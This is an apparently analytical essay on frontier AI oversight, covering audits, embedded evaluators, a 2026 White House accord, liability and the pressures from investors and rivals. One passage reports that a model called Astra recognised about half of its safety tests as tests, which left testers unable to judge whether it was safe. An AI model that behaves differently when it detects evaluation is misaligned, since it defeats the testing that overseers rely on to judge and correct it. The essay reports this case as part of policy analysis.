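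thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that audits will have teeth. The leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a rule that merely required a test might change little. thezvi also expects that a company which wanted to could satisfy a reporting duty with a document written for the purpose. Amodei's proposed law has a partial answer, because regulators could block a release, or even a training run, if they found the risk unacceptable. That would give the finance director a reason to fund the tests, since an unfinished test could hold up the product.

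Congress could also override the state laws with a federal one, a step known as preemption, and it considered doing so in 2025. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further, and thezvi agrees.

Both also want to keep existing liability law, under which companies pay for some of the harm they cause. Liability can raise a ceiling without any rule about budgets. In the earlier example, $6 million of tests would halve an expected harm of $100 million, but the company bore only $5 million of that harm and so had no reason to pay for them. If courts made it bear more than $12 million, the tests would save it more than they cost. Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company might still risk harm so large that it would go bankrupt before paying.

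### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work in a company's offices with access close to an employee's. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer should admit them permanently. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company was following the practices it described, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Infobae reports that they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

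Of all the methods, giving an outside evaluator a desk near the testing team offers outsiders the best chance of seeing a shortfall while there is still time to correct it. The evaluator could notice that a job had waited in the queue for a week, or that three of the ten promised staff had gone back to their old teams. An annual auditor might not find out until months after the release.

Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff this kind of access, including hardware, office space and internal tools. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the agreement excludes some categories of information, such as the designs of its models, which Anthropic considers too likely to leak. OpenAI has run a trial with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. thezvi concludes that the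 companies have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, because protecting their secrets makes such access expensive and annoying to provide.

These exclusions matter less for checking a budget than for judging a model, because an evaluator can count the GPU-hours and people that the safety team received without knowing how the model works inside. Companies may also regard their total compute as secret, but they could let evaluators publish only whether the safety team received what it was promised.

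Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had pushed for more outside oversight, after investigating their contacts with an external researcher. The company said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this, and said they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more cautious with outsiders. A written agreement with embedded evaluators should therefore explicitly allow staff to discuss budgets, refused requests and unfinished tests with them.

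### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is the quickest of these methods but has the weakest legal force. It calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to another summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Elon Musk compared the arrangement to companies "grading each other's homework".

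Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies will form their teams and choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors will apply. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams, so the first deadline may require little more of them than renaming an existing team. A standard could make the commitment more useful by requiring each company to tell the auditor how much it estimates its safety work needs and how much it provided. Without a requirement like this, a team of two people with no compute would meet the deadline.

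### Investors, rivals and small companies

Every voluntary increase in 2026 depends on executives continuing to want it. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that each week of delay lets a rival win customers, investors and researchers with a better model, so no company wants to slow down first. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

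Extra resources also don't guarantee that a company will act on the results. Rodriguez reports that safety testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of the tests as tests, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Three days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Later that month, OpenAI did halt the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

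Anthropic now also has public shareholders, after raising $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market debut on record. Shareholders who invested for rapid growth may dislike a delayed model and the move of 100 engineers off product development. They have little direct power because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust keep most of the votes (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, October 2026). But a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money for chips and harder to keep employees who own shares. Investors did not prevent the delay Anthropic announced 11 days after the listing, but a second or third delay after a bad quarter would be better evidence that the company can resist pressure from them.

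Some critics think the proposed rules would protect the companies that helped write them. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's November essay on these grounds. Le Pogam argued that rules aimed at companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies keep others out. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

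The concern about newcomers is reasonable, because $9 million of tests would take 3% of a $300 million research budget but 0.15% of a $6 billion one. New York's revenue threshold spares small companies, but a company whose revenue passes $500 million must meet the full requirements while it is still far smaller than OpenAI or Google. Fees based on revenue would spread the cost more fairly. If the fees funded a public body to run the standard tests on every frontier model, a newcomer would get the same tests as Google at a price it could afford.
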